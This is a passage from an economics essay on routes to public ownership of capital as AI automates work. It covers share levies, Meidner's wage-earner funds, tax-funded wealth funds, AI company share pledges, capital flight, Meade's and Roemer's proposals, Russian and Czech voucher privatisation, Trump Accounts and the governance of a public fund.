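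The other difficulty is that the levy could deter investment in new companies. They would have to pay it within 90 days of qualifying, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, so for their founders it would be a permanent rule. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $150 million. Its expected value is $15 million, so investors fund it. A 50 per cent levy on success would reduce the expected value to $7.5 million, and investors would not fund it because that is less than the $10 million it needs.

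The threshold also gives companies a reason to stay small. A company whose AI receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would have to give up half its shares. The bill counts companies under common control together, so owners could not avoid the levy by splitting a business into several companies. But they could sell it for cash to a company that has already given up half its shares, because a cash purchase requires no new shares. The levy could therefore strengthen the largest AI companies.

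A levy that applied only to shares that existed on a date before the proposal became public would avoid most of these effects. New companies and new investment would be exempt, and owners could not react in advance. But the public would have no automatic claim on companies founded later, so the fund would have to buy shares in them. American courts might also have to decide whether the levy is a tax or a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

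### Issuing shares gradually

The Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner designed the best-known plan for transferring ownership slowly. Swedish unions in the 1970s negotiated similar pay for similar work in every company. The most profitable companies therefore paid less than they could have afforded, and their owners kept the difference. In a 1975 report for LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, Meidner and two colleagues proposed that larger companies issue new shares every year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to union-controlled funds. Wage earners would own the funds as a group, and nobody could sell an individual portion.

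If a company's yearly profits are 10 per cent of its value, 20 per cent of the profits is 2 per cent of the value. When new shares equal to a fraction i of all existing shares go to the fund each year, and the company issues no others, then after n years

fund's stake = 1 − 1/(1 + i)^n

At 2 per cent a year, the fund owns 18 per cent after 10 years, 33 per cent after 20 and half after 35. The stake grows a little more slowly each year because the new shares also dilute the fund's earlier ones. At 1 per cent, reaching half takes 70 years, and at 5 per cent it takes 14. Since the number of shares depends on profits, the public's stake would grow fastest in the companies that gained most from automation.

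Even if companies issue new shares to the fund gradually, existing owners lose wealth immediately, because share prices fall as soon as investors expect the dilution. Suppose investors require a return of 6 per cent and a company's dividends grow by 2 per cent a year. Its shares are worth the yearly dividend divided by 0.06 − 0.02, or 25 times the dividend. If new issues will dilute each share by 2 per cent a year for ever, dividends per share stop growing, and each share is worth only about 17 times its dividend. Owners therefore lose a third of the value of their shares when the plan is announced, before the fund owns any.

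Issuing shares to the fund every year also discourages new investment. People who put money into the company next year know that the fund will dilute their shares too, so they want projects to earn about 8 per cent instead of 6. Meidner's plan leaves the cash inside the company, which helps companies that can finance investment from profits, but it still discourages outside investors. Gradual issue can therefore reduce investment more than a single levy that people believe will not be repeated.

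Meidner's rule ties the number of new shares to profits, so a company that loses money would issue none. Under a fixed rule of 2 per cent, it would issue shares every year regardless of profit, and if capital earned only 4 per cent, the owners would lose half of their return. But tying new shares to profits gives companies a reason to understate their profits. In 2025 Garman proposed another version of gradual issue, called "supershares".

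Sweden never tried Meidner's original plan. LO adopted it in 1976, but the Social Democrats, the party allied with the unions, lost power that year after more than four decades in government. After returning to office, they passed a much weaker law in 1983, after tens of thousands of people had marched against it in Stockholm. The law created five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a charge on payrolls. No fund could hold 8 per cent or more of the votes in a listed company, and contributions were to end in 1990. The centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished the funds, and much of their money went to foundations for scientific research.

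The Swedish funds bought their shares, so they are weak evidence of how compulsory share issues affect investment, but they are more useful for understanding the politics. A slow transfer gives its opponents several elections in which to stop it. Even under Meidner's rule, seven years of contributions at 2 per cent would have produced a stake of only 13 per cent. Nobody received a regular payment from the Swedish funds, so few voters lost any income when the funds disappeared. If automation makes strikes less effective during the transfer, the unions that first supported it may lose the power to defend it before it is complete.

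### Buying capital with taxes

When a government buys shares at the market price, the sellers lose nothing. The taxpayers who fund the purchase bear the cost, so the choice of tax determines how much the policy redistributes. If the tax falls on wages, workers are in effect saving through the state. They may gain from low fees and a broad mix of shares, but the policy transfers no wealth to them from existing owners.

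The market price also reflects the profits that investors already expect. Suppose investors expect automation to double a company's profits, and its share price has doubled as a result. A fund that buys now earns only an ordinary return on the higher price, and the sellers keep the gain. The fund earns more than that only if automation turns out better for owners than investors expected. A share levy captures the gains that investors already foresee because the public doesn't pay for the shares.

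In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI has eroded wages. The case for these taxes is that they do not penalise saving, whereas a tax on the normal return does. If the normal return, the minimum that makes people willing to save, is 4 per cent a year, a 30 per cent tax on it leaves 2.8 per cent. After 40 years, $1 of savings grows to $3.02 instead of $4.80, so the saver can buy 37 per cent less, while someone who spends the dollar at once loses nothing to the tax. A consumption tax takes the same fraction of the money whether it is spent now or in 40 years.

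A new consumption tax also falls on existing wealth. If a tax adds 10 per cent to prices, a fortune of $1 million buys as much as $909,000 did before. For the owner, this resembles a one-off levy of 9 per cent. Like such a levy, it does little harm to investment if it comes as a surprise. The burden is heavier for poor households, which spend nearly everything they receive, so the government would have to return some of the money to them.

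However, owners who reinvest their profits would pay little. Someone with an income of $1 billion who spends $10 million would be taxed only on that $10 million and would use the rest to buy capital, which is a drawback if the aim is to change who owns production. Korinek and Lockwood argue that in the longer run, if autonomous AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources themselves, human consumption will become too small a tax base, and governments will have to tax the AI systems directly.

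Taxes on exceptional profits (those above the normal return) can raise money from those owners with less harm to investment. Suppose $100 invested for a year must bring back at least $104 to be worthwhile, and a patent lets it bring back $130. A 60 per cent tax on the extra $26 takes $15.60 and leaves the investor with $114.40, which is still more than the $104 needed.

It is hard to tell which profits in AI are exceptional. Suppose ten laboratories each spend $1 billion on research, nine fail and one becomes worth $12 billion. Together they turned $10 billion into only $12 billion, even though the winner's profit looks enormous. A 60 per cent tax on everything the winner earned above 4 per cent would leave it with $5.4 billion. Anyone who had invested in all ten would have lost nearly half of their money, and would not do so again. The tax avoids this only if the government also refunds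 60 per cent of the losses at the nine that failed, and most governments would find it hard to pay failed AI companies.

Buying a large stake with tax revenue would take a long time. In the example below, the government spends 5 per cent of GDP every year on shares for a public fund. This is $1.6 trillion at first and would require a tax of about 8 per cent on household spending. GDP and national wealth grow by 2 per cent a year, and the fund earns 4 per cent, all of which it reinvests. The fund's stake is shown as a percentage of all American household and nonprofit wealth. The levy and the new issues give the public a stake only in the companies they cover, and the table assumes that nothing from outside dilutes the public's shares.

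| Route | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 50% levy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New shares of 2% a year | 2% | 18% | 33% | 50% |
| Purchases worth 5% of GDP a year | 0.8% | 9% | 20% | 40% |

For all those years households would pay the tax and receive nothing from the fund. If the fund paid out its returns from the start, it would grow much more slowly. The same tax revenue could instead support people immediately as a basic income, but that would leave the public with no capital. A government therefore has to decide how much to spend on people who have already lost their wages and how much to save for people who will lose them later.

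Borrowing would be quicker. The federal government could borrow $7 trillion and buy as many shares as Sanders's levy would bring in, but this would raise its debt by a fifth. If the shares earned 4 per cent and the debt cost 2 per cent after inflation, the fund would have half as much to spend as one that had received its shares free. The government would still owe the full $7 trillion if share prices crashed.

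### What the companies have offered

Some AI companies have proposed to share ownership voluntarily. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so it invites discussion of a fund without committing OpenAI to anything.

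OpenAI has discussed giving the American government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent and describes the shares as a donation. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the conversations were very preliminary.

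Divided among American adults, $42.6 billion is $158 each, which would yield about $6 a year at a 4 per cent return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute the same percentage. This condition makes sense because a company that gave away shares alone would become less attractive to investors than its rivals. But Congress would probably have to require all the companies to contribute, which would hardly be voluntary. At 5 per cent, the contribution would bring in a tenth of what Sanders's bill would take from the same companies.

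Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, makes a more definite commitment of 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund's possible size depends on how Anthropic measures these increases. If each is measured from the level reached by the last, tenfold growth includes five increases, and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If each is half of the original baseline, tenfold growth includes 18, and the fund could reach 41 per cent.

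The fund has no fixed group of beneficiaries. Anthropic lists large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses, and gives workers affected by AI as an example of a cause. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, a structure it chose so that it could switch between forms of giving. A displaced worker would therefore have no legal claim on the money.

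ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the new fund and earlier pledges by founders and staff together dedicate about 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to the public good. This is a large gift by the standards of philanthropy, but the donors choose how to use it, and one company's shares are a risky source of income to live on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not expect gifts to be enough if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He wrote in June that many workers would probably need long-term income support. According to Roll Call, he suggested paying for it with taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and named universal capital accounts as another option.

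Voluntary offers of shares cost the public nothing and discourage little investment, since the owners agree to them. They are most useful early, while companies still want permits, electricity and goodwill from governments. To make the public's holding secure, a government would need a shareholder that the company does not control, a written rule on who benefits, and protection against dilution. Without that protection, a 5 per cent gift would shrink to 2.5 per cent if the company doubled its number of shares to raise money.

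### When capital can leave

Every compulsory route is harder to use if owners can move their capital to a country that takes less. Suppose investors can earn 6 per cent abroad without tax, and a country taxes a quarter of the return on capital invested there. Investors will keep money in that country only if it earns at least 8 per cent before tax, because three quarters of 8 is 6. Capital leaves until what remains is scarce enough to earn 8 per cent. The owners who moved their capital avoid the tax. If capital and labour are still gross complements, workers pay part of it through lower wages, because they have fewer machines to work with.

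Governments also compete for capital by cutting taxes. A small country has the most to gain, because it gives up little revenue from the few companies it already has and may attract many from elsewhere. Companies now stay in expensive places partly because skilled people live there. Full automation would remove that reason, which could make the competition fiercer. But companies would still need land, electricity and courts that protect their property, and power stations would still be hard to move.

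Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. The bill tries to prevent this by still treating some companies as American after they move. A foreign company that takes over an American AI company counts as American if the American company's former shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers work mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

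These rules would make it hard to leave California on paper while staying there. They would do less to stop the founder of the next AI company from starting it in another country. The bill's definition of an AI company includes foreign companies, but the US government would have difficulty forcing one to issue shares.

One advantage of a share levy is that a company cannot escape it by moving after it has taken effect. If the public owns half of a company that then moves from California to Singapore, the public still owns half, and its dividends come from the profits of the whole company. In contrast, a company that moves to escape a yearly tax avoids all later payments. Moving also avoids later share issues under gradual issue, so a company facing new issues of 2 per cent a year has a reason to leave as early as possible. A single levy gives owners a reason to leave only before it takes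 effect, which is another argument for choosing a base date in the past.

Even if the public owned shares in a company, the other owners could set up a second company abroad, sell it the first company's best software for very little and collect the profits there. Ordinary minority shareholders face the same danger, and company law lets them sue over unfair deals. A public fund would need staff who could notice such deals and the legal right to challenge them in the country where the company ends up.

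Contributions based on domestic sales avoid the question of where a company is. Each country would receive

stake = levy rate × sales in that country / worldwide sales

If the rate is 50 per cent and a company makes 30 per cent of its sales in the United States, the American public receives 15 per cent of the company, whether its head office is in Texas or Dubai. Customers are much harder to move than head offices. If every country used the same formula, their stakes would add up to 50 per cent, so companies would not be taxed twice.

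This approach would also help countries that have customers for AI but no AI companies. Their governments otherwise have to buy foreign shares with whatever tax revenue they can raise. But a country with few customers has little power to enforce the formula, because a company could stop selling there. Countries that are home to the companies might treat the contribution as a tariff and retaliate. A company can also avoid the contribution by selling to an intermediary in a country that doesn't require one. To prevent this, the formula has to count sales where the final user is.

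Consumption taxes also depend on where customers are, so a company cannot avoid them by producing elsewhere. But rich consumers can move, and taxing them when they give up residence would prevent only part of the revenue loss.

An international agreement could stop countries from undercutting one another. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. A later deal exempted American groups from the main rules, which shows that a powerful country can easily weaken such an agreement. The minimum is also far below the 44 to 69 per cent of net income that, by the earlier calculation, the American public would have to collect under full automation. Countries would have to agree on much higher contributions while a few of them were home to most of the companies that would pay.

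## Choosing who would hold the capital

A government that can claim part of the income from capital can pay people cash from taxes, hold shares in a public fund, or give each person their own shares. The choice determines who votes at shareholder meetings, who can sell the shares, and who could end the payments, even though a household might receive the same amount in each case if all capital earned the same return and no law ever changed.

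### How much control people would get

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the options by how much control citizens would have over capital, as opposed to the income from it. Gifts from rich owners come with no control. A universal basic income gives citizens a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a social wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state. Equipment that citizens could physically switch off would give them the most control.

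| Arrangement | What each person has | Who votes the shares | What could end the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A legal right to cash | Present owners | Lawmakers cut the payment, or companies avoid the tax |
| Social wealth fund | A claim on a common fund | The fund's managers | Lawmakers change the fund's rules, or its companies fail |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | The person, or a manager acting for them | The person sells, lawmakers take the shares, or the companies fail |

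Trammell and Ho warn that control has several dimensions. A democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as millions of separate shareholders. If 270 million American adults owned a company equally, preventing a $10 billion mistake would be worth $37 to each of them, and a single vote would almost never decide the matter. Most people would sensibly ignore the meetings or let a professional vote for them, so their shares would give them an income but little influence over the company.

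### Letting people buy their own capital

People who want capital could also buy it with their basic income. Trammell and Ho compare giving people a basic income instead of capital to giving poor people cash instead of food stamps. With cash, a person who distrusts the state could buy voting shares or a family farm. Someone who cares only about the return could buy slightly cheaper shares without votes, and someone who trusts the state to keep paying could buy no capital at all.

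Trammell and Ho also give reasons for the state to provide capital directly. People may save too little or invest badly because they are used to being able to earn a living and rely on the state. Concentrated ownership could also harm everyone if the richest owners used their machines to dominate politics. A person who sells shares adds slightly to that danger, but the sale price doesn't include the harm to others. A large fund also costs less to run per person and can buy into private companies closed to small savers.

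Lower costs are a good reason to offer people a public fund, but they don't justify making anyone use it. The arguments for compulsion are that people may make poor decisions and that their choices may harm others. The second argument applies even if everyone invests wisely.

Cash would also be a slow way to spread ownership. Someone who received the $12,000 basic income in Nayebi's model and saved a tenth of it each year at a 4 per cent return would have about $114,000 after 40 years, which would yield about $4,600 a year. A tenant who needed the whole payment for rent and food would never build up any capital.

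### Meade's comparison of private and public ownership

The British economist James Meade compared widespread private ownership with public ownership in lectures in Stockholm in May 1964. Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, started from the two purposes of a wage, which are to show employers how scarce labour is and to give workers an income. Automation could raise output per worker while lowering the output an extra worker adds. If unions or the law then kept wages high, employers would hire fewer people. If wages fell, nearly everyone who wanted a job could find one, but most of the income would go to a few owners.

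Meade used British figures for 1959 to show how much the distribution of property would then matter. The 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes received about 66 per cent of income from property and 17 per cent of earnings. Their share of all personal income was therefore

0.66 × (1 − q) + 0.17 × q

where q is the proportion of personal income that comes from earnings. They received 24 per cent of all income if q was 85 per cent, and would receive 29 per cent if automation lowered q to 75 per cent. By the same formula, they would receive 61 per cent if q fell to 10 per cent.

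Meade proposed letting wages fall as far as efficiency required and giving people income from property as well. In what he called a property-owning democracy, everyone would own a moderate amount of property, and investment trusts would pool it to spread the risk. People could then choose more freely whether to work. Employers would have to pay well for unpleasant jobs, and people could act, paint or play sport for neighbours as rich as themselves instead of serving a few millionaires.

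He preferred this to relying only on taxes and benefits, partly because property gives its owner independence. A person with savings can defy an employer or an official and live on the savings for a while, whereas someone with the same income but no property has to keep one or the other satisfied.

Under public ownership, the state would collect the profits and pay everyone an equal social dividend. Meade saw an advantage in this when the country needs to save more. If it needed an extra $1,000 per adult for new machines, the state could cut everyone's dividend by that amount, and nobody could avoid the cut by working or saving less. If citizens owned the capital, the state would have to raise the money through taxes, and most taxes reduce the reward for earning or saving more.

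Meade also distinguished between what a state manages and what it owns after subtracting its debts:

net public ownership = (property the state manages − national debt) / all property

Britain had about £50 billion of property. The state managed £21 billion of it, or 42 per cent, but owed £28 billion, so its net ownership was minus 14 per cent of the country's property. Comparing assets with debts is also useful for Sanders's proposed fund. At a 4 per cent return, its $7 trillion of shares would earn $280 billion a year, while the existing federal debt of $34.9 trillion would cost about $700 billion a year at 2 per cent real interest.

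Meade favoured a mixture of private and public property, though he admitted he could not say where the best balance lay. Private property gives people security, but a state that owns little needs higher taxes, which discourage work. For example, a government could make every citizen a millionaire by giving each one £1 million of its own debt, but it would have to tax away nearly all their income to pay the interest. Under full automation, the effect of taxes on work would be a weaker objection to private property, because production would no longer depend on people's willingness to work, though taxes could still discourage investment.

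Private property would not stay evenly spread without further measures. Meade proposed taxing each person on the total they had received in gifts and inheritances over their lifetime. A rich parent could then greatly reduce the tax bill by dividing a fortune among many people who had inherited little, instead of leaving it all to one child. His programme also included eugenic measures to lower birth rates among people with low earning capacity. These measures are indefensible, and his case for spreading property doesn't depend on them.

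### Roemer's coupons

In 1994, the American economist John Roemer proposed another way to keep ownership from concentrating, which *Equal Shares* (Roemer 1996) discusses. People would buy goods with ordinary money and shares in companies with coupons, and nobody could legally trade coupons for money.

On reaching adulthood, each citizen would receive coupons worth an equal part of the country's companies. They would use the coupons to buy shares, which would pay dividends in ordinary money and give them votes for some of each company's directors. They could exchange their shares for others at the coupon price, but not give them away or sell them for dollars. At death, the shares and any unspent coupons would return to the state, which would pass them on to new adults.

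Roemer (1997), in *Limited Privatization in the Presence of Public Bads*, calls a scheme in which shares trade only for coupons "limited privatization", to distinguish it from one that lets people sell their shares for ordinary money. Some inequality would remain, because a person whose shares doubled in coupon value could exchange them for shares that paid twice a neighbour's dividends. But someone with a fortune in dollars could not use it to buy the shares of people who were short of cash.

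Because of the separation, companies can't sell new shares to raise dollars for a factory. In Roemer's plan, they would borrow from state banks, and the state would convert the coupons they received into dollars. Hahnel, in *A Future for Socialism*, writes that Roemer would organise companies into groups modelled on Japanese conglomerates, each under a large bank that lent to its companies and monitored their managers. The state would therefore have considerable power over which companies could grow. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues that the scheme would give firms, shareholders, officials and entrepreneurs perverse incentives.

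People would also have strong reasons to evade the ban on selling. Suppose a young adult's shares pay $2,000 a year, and a rich neighbour offers $24,000 now for the next 40 years of dividends. The neighbour would earn about 8 per cent a year. The young adult would still legally own the shares but receive nothing from them during those 40 years. A company could also defeat the ban by selling its machines and paying out the proceeds as a single dividend. People who wanted cash would exchange their other shares for shares in such companies.

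According to the Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism*, Roemer wanted to restrict international flows of capital mainly to stop citizens from cashing in their coupons indirectly. He later doubted that the scheme could work. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *John Roemer changes his mind on a bunch of things, including socialism* (2014), he wrote that greedy people could get around the rules and concentrate corporate wealth again. He now thought that private companies combined with heavy redistribution had the best record. To stop people from getting around it, a ban on selling shares also has to cover promises of future dividends and companies that pay out their capital.

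### What happened when people could sell

In the early 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia gave their citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them trade. Russia began offering 148 million vouchers in October 1992, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Each had a face value of about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, and people had until mid-1994 to use it. They could buy shares in the company they worked for, bid at a public auction or give the voucher to an investment fund.

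The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reports that 30 per cent of Russians sold their vouchers for cash, and only about 46 per cent invested them as the programme intended. Some gave them to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money. The newspaper's more favourable *Praise for the Voucher* reports that Russia had more than 40 million shareholders, more than the United States and Britain combined, though control can still be very concentrated in a country with many shareholders.

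Company insiders gained much of that control because the programme favoured them. According to *Voucher Privatization in Russia*, the reformers needed the support of managers and employees as well as the public, so they held a closed round of share sales before the public auctions. The investment funds had much less influence. About 500 active funds collected 23.2 per cent of the vouchers, but galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* puts their stake in the privatised companies at only about 6 per cent.

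Russia's richest businessmen gained some of their largest companies in another way, which a ban on selling vouchers could not have prevented. According to Wikipedia's *Privatization in Russia*, the government borrowed from banks in 1995 and put up stakes in major state companies as security. Favoured insiders controlled the auctions, and the government did not repay the loans, so the lenders acquired the companies very cheaply.

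In Czechoslovakia, investment funds took control. An adult could buy a book of vouchers for about $35, according to McGraw Hill's *Voucher privatization in Czechoslovakia*. Fewer than a million people had signed up by the original deadline. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* reports that interest surged when a fund named Harvard, and then others, guaranteed to buy people's shares for at least 10,000 or 15,000 crowns, compared with the 1,000 crowns the voucher book had cost. *Investment Privatization* reports that funds collected 72 per cent of the voucher points in the first wave. By 1996, about 15 funds owned two thirds of all shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

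Many Czechs who handed their vouchers to a fund still had a claim on the profits, but the fund's managers controlled the companies and could gain more by looting them than by improving them. Czechs called this looting "tunnelling". Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of a company and pays its manager 2 per cent of its assets each year. If the manager makes the company worth $10 million more, the fund gains $2 million and the manager's yearly fee rises by $40,000. If the manager instead gets the company to sell the manager's own firm a building for $1 million less than it is worth, the manager gains $1 million at once.

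Some of the causes were specific to those countries. When people had to choose their investments, there was little company law, barely a stock market and few reliable accounts, and high inflation had wiped out many Russians' savings. Some of the Czech funds belonged to banks that the state still owned, as TOL's *Economic Crime* points out, so the privatisation was partly an illusion. An American who received shares in a broad index fund today would know what they were worth.

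People without savings would still sell assets to pay for food, and people who can't judge companies would still hand their votes to someone who may misuse them. *Voucher privatization* (Boycko et al.) argues from the Czech and Russian cases that voucher schemes can be politically feasible and economically efficient. But it judges them as a way to take companies out of state hands, whereas a replacement for wages has to keep paying households for life.

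### The cost of a ban on selling

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings of universal basic capital, because otherwise it would stop reducing inequality. If 3 per cent of the remaining owners sold all their holdings each year, 60 per cent of the original owners would have none left after 30 years. Most of them might have had good reasons to sell, but the buyers would be people with spare money, so ownership would become concentrated again.

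A ban on selling shares would harm owners in ways that Growiec and colleagues don't discuss. A woman with two years to live and $500,000 of shares that pay $20,000 a year could spend only about $40,000 from them before she died. A younger owner could not sell shares to start a business or pay for an operation, and a bank would not accept them as security for a loan. The ban would also remove part of the independence that Meade valued, because people in a dispute could still live on their dividends but could no longer draw on their capital.

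Two measures could reduce these drawbacks without letting private buyers accumulate shares. The public fund could advance an owner one year's income of $20,000 and recover it over ten years at 4 per cent, which would lower the owner's yearly income to about $17,500 during that time. It could also buy back up to a fifth of a person's holding at the market price and keep those shares for new adults. The woman in the example could then raise $100,000, though her income would fall to $16,000. The law would also have to stop lenders from seizing the remaining shares, because otherwise owners could in effect sell their whole holding by borrowing against it and defaulting.

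If the state gave new adults only the shares of people who had died, as in Roemer's plan, the size of each grant would depend on how many people died and how many came of age. If 100 owners died and 120 people came of age, each newcomer would receive five sixths of a holding, while older owners kept full holdings. A common fund could avoid this by dividing its income equally among everyone alive. People would have no shares to sell, but the law would still have to stop them from signing away their future payments.

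### Trump Accounts

The United States already has individual investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts, which Congress created in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Most children under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, but the government deposits $1,000 only for American children, and only those born from 2025 through 2028 (Cannon, 2026, *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout what Trump Accounts did*).

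Families and others can together add up to $5,000 a year, a limit that will rise with inflation. An employer can provide up to $2,500 of that. Deposits from governments and charities for broad groups of children don't count towards the limit. The money must go into funds that follow a broad index of mainly American shares and charge yearly fees of at most 0.1 per cent. The law excludes funds that follow a single industry.

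Families generally can't withdraw money before the year the child turns 18. From then on, the account follows most of the rules for an ordinary retirement account. The owner pays income tax on withdrawals, except for the part that came from deposits that had already been taxed. The owner usually pays a further 10 per cent tax on taxable amounts withdrawn before age 59½. Exceptions to this extra tax include college costs and a limited amount towards a first home.

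Private donors have added money. In December 2025, Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, enough to give 25 million children $250 each. The money is mainly for children aged ten or under who were born too early for the government's $1,000 and live in areas with a median income below $150,000. The investor Ray Dalio pledged $250 each for about 300,000 children in Connecticut. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America promised to match the government's $1,000 for their employees' eligible children. These matching payments depend on a parent's job, so they would end when parents lost their jobs and most needed to replace their wages.

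The accounts show that a government can set up individual ownership with low fees and a broad mix of shares. But they are far too small to live on. At a 4 per cent return after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,030 in 18 years, which would yield $81 a year. A child would need about $617,000 at birth to have $1.25 million at 18.

The accounts may also increase inequality. If a family adds $5,000 every year for 18 years, its child will have about $130,000, or 64 times as much as a child who receives only the government's deposit. The children can withdraw the money when they become adults, and those with poor parents are the most likely to need it. For the accounts to spread ownership, the government would have to contribute most of the money and limit withdrawals for much longer.

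Cannon, a technology investor, proposes similar accounts for adults and estimates that $1,000 for each would cost about $270 billion. Owners could cash out their gains every couple of years. At a 4 per cent return, even a $5,000 account would yield only $200 a year. Cannon acknowledges that the accounts would not replace a lost job.

Individual accounts also don't settle who controls the companies. A child with a Trump Account owns part of a fund, but the fund's managers normally vote the companies' shares. If every American held capital this way, a few large investment firms could gain much of the voting power, as the Czech funds did. Strict rules and public accounts would make looting much harder, though.

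### Who would run a public fund

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public shareholdings could give people a say in how a few AI companies change work and public debate. They point out that many European and Asian governments own parts of large companies, which can help keep jobs in their countries. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen American companies, including 10 per cent of Intel, a chip maker. The Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid, but one successful investment is weak evidence that officials choose well. Wilkins and Tucker criticise the administration for acting with almost no public debate.

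Political goals can conflict with the fund's duty to provide an income. A politician might press the fund to keep a factory open in an important district or to invest in a supporter's company. If such decisions lowered the return on a $7 trillion fund from 4 to 3 per cent, each American adult would lose about $260 a year. A person who relied on $1.25 million of capital would lose $12,500 a year from the same drop. The public may sometimes want to pay for a local factory, but it should be able to see the price, which is easier if the legislature subsidises the factory openly.

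Norway limits political pressure by investing its oil fund only abroad and generally holding no more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company. An American fund could copy the limit on votes, but it could hardly invest only abroad, because American companies own much of the capital whose income it is meant to share.

The state would also regulate companies that it partly owned, and could be tempted to weaken rules that reduced their profits. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $12 billion of damage to the public and cost AI companies $10 billion in profits. The rule is worth having, but if a public fund owns half of the companies, it loses $5 billion that it could have paid to voters. They would notice the smaller payment at once, while the damage might be years away. This temptation is a reason to keep the people who manage the fund separate from those who write and enforce the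 rules. It is not a reason to prefer cash to shares, because a government that took half of the profits in tax to pay for a basic income would face the same temptation.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that public ownership would give the government reasons to make sure AI companies never fail. Suppose a rescue costs the government $150 billion and saves a company that would be worth $200 billion afterwards and nothing otherwise. If the public owns half the company, its shares would be worth $100 billion, so it would lose $50 billion on the rescue, while the private owners would gain $100 billion without contributing. Ministers might still go ahead to avoid cutting payments to households. A law could require the company to issue new shares to the government in return for any rescue money, so that the private owners paid for most of the rescue.

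Under Sanders's plan, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and block decisions it thought harmful. The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that the fund could not both control the companies and pay families. Sanders promises a dividend of 5 per cent a year, but technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay dividends of only about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the fund would have to sell 4.5 per cent of its shares every year to make up the difference. Its stake would fall below half immediately and reach about 32 per cent after ten years.

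The objection is strong while AI companies need all their cash to grow, but weaker once they have more than they can usefully invest. They can then pay larger dividends or buy back shares from all owners in proportion, which would leave the fund's percentage unchanged. Cameron also argues that ordinary regulation would control AI companies more simply. That is probably right for safety rules that should apply to every company. But regulation would not give households an income or protect the fund against unfair deals between the companies and their private owners.

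A public fund might copy the votes of the other shareholders to avoid politics, but this would increase the power of the largest private owner. If the other shareholders cast 60 per cent of their votes for a merger, the fund would do the same. Where the fund owned half of a company, a founder with 26 per cent of the shares would have a majority of the private votes, and the fund's copying would turn that into a majority of all votes. It would be safer for the fund to vote independently on a short list of matters, such as dilution, deals with insiders and the sale of major assets, and to publish its reasons for each vote.

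### AI companies alone or the whole market

A fund that held only AI companies would do well if those companies kept most of the gains from automation. But customers, chip makers, electricity producers or landowners could receive the gains instead. Suppose AI laboratories make up a tenth of the whole market, and each fund below starts with $100.

| What happens to the value of companies | AI laboratories only | Whole market |
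|---|---|---|
| Laboratories triple, others do not change | $300 | $120 |
| Laboratories lose 80%, others double | $20 | $182 |
| Laboratories and others double | $200 | $200 |

A household that had lost its wages could bear a smaller gain in the first case much more easily than an 80 per cent loss in the second. Roemer similarly argued that worker ownership in industries that use a lot of capital would force workers to put all their wealth into one company.

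If Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware will eventually earn far more than software, a fund that sold its other assets to buy AI laboratories could collect large profits for some years and then lose its income just as machines took over most work. Sanders's fund would face less of this risk because it would also own hardware companies, but it would still exclude farmland, housing and most of the companies that use AI.

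Past returns are a poor guide to this choice. Cannon recommends an index of technology shares, citing the Nasdaq-100's return of 21 per cent a year over the past decade, which turned $1,000 into about $6,700. At that rate, $1,000 would become $304,000 after 30 years. The economy could not plausibly grow fast enough to support such returns for a whole population. Cannon acknowledges that they may not continue.

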